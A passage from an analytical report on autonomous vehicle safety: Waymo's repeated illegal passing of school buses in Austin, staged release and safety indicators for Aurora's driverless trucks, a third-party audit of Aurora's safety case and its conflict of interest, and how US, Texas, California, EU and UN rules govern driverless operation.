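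Waymo vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin. The school district had documented 19 violations by late November 2025, when an NHTSA official emailed Waymo about them (Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By mid-January the count was 24 (Ekbatani (2026), *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Another followed on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards. Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

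At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", which is the kind of bad advice that a vehicle should reject, but the car drove past the extended stop arms.

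Waymo may therefore have fixed the fault it found without making sure that its cars stayed stopped for school buses. Koopman also concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully address the problem. NHTSA has not yet made a finding. Waymo says the fix passed validation, but the recall report doesn't give the number of tests. If, for example, the cars passed 300 school-bus tests without a mistake, up to 1 percent of real encounters could still go wrong. A fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week could then commit ten violations a week.

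Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. School Bus Fleet notes that Austin has recorded thousands of stop-arm violations in one school year, mostly by people. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. But without the number of encounters, nobody can say whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than people. A fault in shared software can also repeat across a whole fleet.

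While Waymo looked for a complete fix, it could have stopped driving during the hours when children board and leave buses, as the Austin district asked. That would have narrowed the ODD with little loss of safety elsewhere. The January violation happened at 7:55 a.m., so Waymo's cars were evidently still on the road during those hours.

### Staged release and safety indicators

A developer can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few trucks first. Suppose a new version makes a dangerous mistake once every 20,000 miles, and each truck drives 500 miles a day. In a week, a fleet of 200 trucks would make about 35 such mistakes, while ten trucks would make about two.

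The fault may also not appear in the small group. Ten trucks have about a 17 percent chance of getting through that week without a mistake. For a fault that occurs once in a million miles, that chance is 97 percent. Staged release therefore protects mainly against common faults, and rare ones still have to show up in simulation or in the risk estimate.

Safety indicators can give an earlier warning than collisions. Aurora tracks measures such as hard braking, distance to other road users, reaction times and system faults. The company notes that braking hard once may be the right response, but a rising rate is a sign that something has changed. If ten trucks normally brake hard 70 times in 35,000 miles and do so 95 times over the same distance with the new version, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but heavier traffic might explain it.

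General indicators would not have caught the school-bus fault, because a car that moves off gently appears normal on them even when it is breaking the law. Each main claim in the safety case therefore needs its own indicator. For the unlit car, this could be the distance at which trucks first detect stopped vehicles at night. The developer should decide in advance what value of each indicator will make it withdraw the update, because waiting another week is easy to justify once the trucks are earning money.

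Aurora began introducing its new trucks in stages in July 2026. Lockridge reports that the trucks started on the Dallas-Houston route, with other routes to follow. Aurora's plan to reach 200 trucks by the end of the year leaves less time to learn from each stage.

### The Edge Case audit

In June 2026 Edge Case, a safety engineering company, announced the results of a three-month audit of Aurora's safety case. The auditors compared the case with NHTSA's safety elements and with standards including UL 4600 and ISO 26262, and found it "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

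Edge Case's review was broader than Aurora's earlier outside audit, in which the German inspection company TÜV SÜD examined how Aurora manages safety as an organisation in 2024. Edge Case looked at the structure of the whole argument and at a sample of its claims. Edge Case's staff chose the sample themselves, so Aurora could not steer them towards its best evidence.

The announcement does not give the sample size. Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* calls the sample "representative", a word that does not appear in Edge Case's text. Suppose ten of the 1,000 claims in a safety case have poor evidence. A random sample of 50 claims would miss all ten about 60 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 would miss them about 3 percent of the time. Auditors can do better by picking the claims whose failure would hurt the most people, but readers would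 need to know that they did so.

Edge Case's announcement also listed no weaknesses, rejected claims or corrections. A three-month audit of a system this complex would normally find some, and readers could learn more from them than from the praise. The announcement says the audit confirmed that Aurora's claims "are backed by hard facts", but checking a sample can't support a conclusion that broad. Even a sound safety case also doesn't measure how often the trucks collide.

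Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. The announcement discloses this and states that he does not help select projects or review or influence reports. That rules out direct interference if the companies keep to it. Even so, the auditors knew that their client's chief executive helps oversee their employer, and Aurora had hired Edge Case for the work. There is no evidence that this changed the result, but the audit should carry less weight than one by a firm without such a tie, particularly while readers cannot check the findings.

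Edge Case finished its audit before Aurora launched its new truck and hardware in July. Aurora closed a safety case for that truck before the launch, but the announcement does not say whether the audit covered that safety case.

### The observer in the cab

Aurora began driverless service on 1 May 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat, although an observer rode in the sleeper compartment. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that on 20 May Aurora put a person back in the front at the request of PACCAR, which made the trucks.

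Tech.co's *Driverless Truck Company Aurora Adds Humans to Driver Seats* quotes Urmson as saying that PACCAR had asked for the observer "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". Aurora told Heavy Duty Trucking that there was no safety or technical problem. Urmson's explanation is not very satisfying, because an observer who does not control the truck would do little about dangerous parts. If the parts were not dangerous, the request probably had more to do with PACCAR's reputation or liability, which is roughly what Tech.co presumed.

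Aurora says that because the software does all the driving, observers need not follow the federal limits on driving time (Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*).

In July 2026 Aurora removed the observer by switching to a new fleet of International trucks. PACCAR had not withdrawn its objection. That month PACCAR's chief executive said the company had "no plans to take the driver out at this point in time", according to Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now*. The article mentions one exception, PACCAR's Peterbilt trucks that use Kodiak's software on private roads. FreightWaves reports that Volvo had not fully approved driverless operation either. A member of Aurora's roadside assistance team may still ride in the back of the new trucks on some trips, but does not supervise the driving.

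A truck maker can hold up a release that the software developer's board has approved. This is a useful extra check, but outsiders would learn more from it if the truck maker published its reasons.

### What the law requires

Approval means that a public authority examines evidence and gives permission before a truck drives. With self-declaration, the company states that it meets the requirements, and the authority may check later. Crash reporting provides information only after a crash. The next table shows the position in December 2026.

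| Jurisdiction | Before driverless operation | Once trucks are on the road |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against equipment standards. No approval of the driving software | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| Texas | State authorisation, based mainly on the company's declarations | The state can suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
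| California | Separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment | Reports to the state, which can restrict or suspend permits |
| European Union | Approval of the vehicle type after an authority reviews documents, audits the manufacturer and runs tests | Reports to the authority, which can withdraw approval |
| UN rules | The regulation in force for automated lane keeping requires a driver. A broader one was due to follow | Monitoring and reporting under the new rules |

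Aurora fits its system to trucks that their manufacturers have already certified under federal rules. It publishes its safety report voluntarily, but a 2021 NHTSA order, which the agency partly relaxed in 2025, requires crash reporting. FMCSA's warning-beacon exemption adds further reporting duties. The Truck Safety Coalition, an advocacy group quoted by Land Line, complained that FMCSA had let the industry experiment "with such a scarcity of information".

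Texas tightened its rules with a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807. Since May 2026, companies have needed authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles for commercial driverless operation. They must declare, among other things, that the vehicle can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition, and they must supply a plan for first responders. They do not have to prove a collision rate, so the authorisation relies heavily on the companies' own declarations.

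California long kept heavy autonomous trucks off its roads. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Kodiak began hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles under new rules in September 2026, with a safety driver on board. The state's 2025 draft rules required 500,000 test miles at each stage before a heavy truck could advance to the next. California can also restrict vehicles after approving them. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways after the company's cars entered active construction zones, and Waymo then halted freeway driving across the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy.

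The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The rules cover trucks that carry goods between fixed hubs, but at first applied only to vehicles built in small numbers. Member states still decide where these vehicles may drive.

The existing UN regulation on automated lane keeping does not cover trucks with no one in the cab. A UN working group agreed on draft rules for driverless vehicles in January 2026 and sent them for a vote in June. The drafts call for a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and reports on vehicles in service. Even on that timetable, the binding version could not take effect before about January 2027. Countries that apply it would recognise each other's approvals. The United States does not belong to the UN agreement behind it, and a parallel text is meant for the United States and other countries that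 rely on self-certification.

### Questions for an outside judge

A customer, insurer or regulator could put these questions to any developer:

- Which truck, software version, route and weather does the safety case cover, and are those the ones in use today?
- What finding would defeat each main claim, and who is looking for it?
- How many failed requirements has the board accepted as risks, and what do they add up to in collisions per mile?
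- Who can veto a release, and does that person's pay depend on the launch date?
- When did the board last delay a release, and why?
- After the latest retraining, which tests did engineers skip, and how did they know that the old results still held?
- Which indicator would make the company withdraw an update, and how quickly could it reach every truck?
- Who chose and paid the auditor, how large was the sample, and can an outsider read the findings that went against the company?
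- Which statements has a public authority checked, and which has the company only declared?
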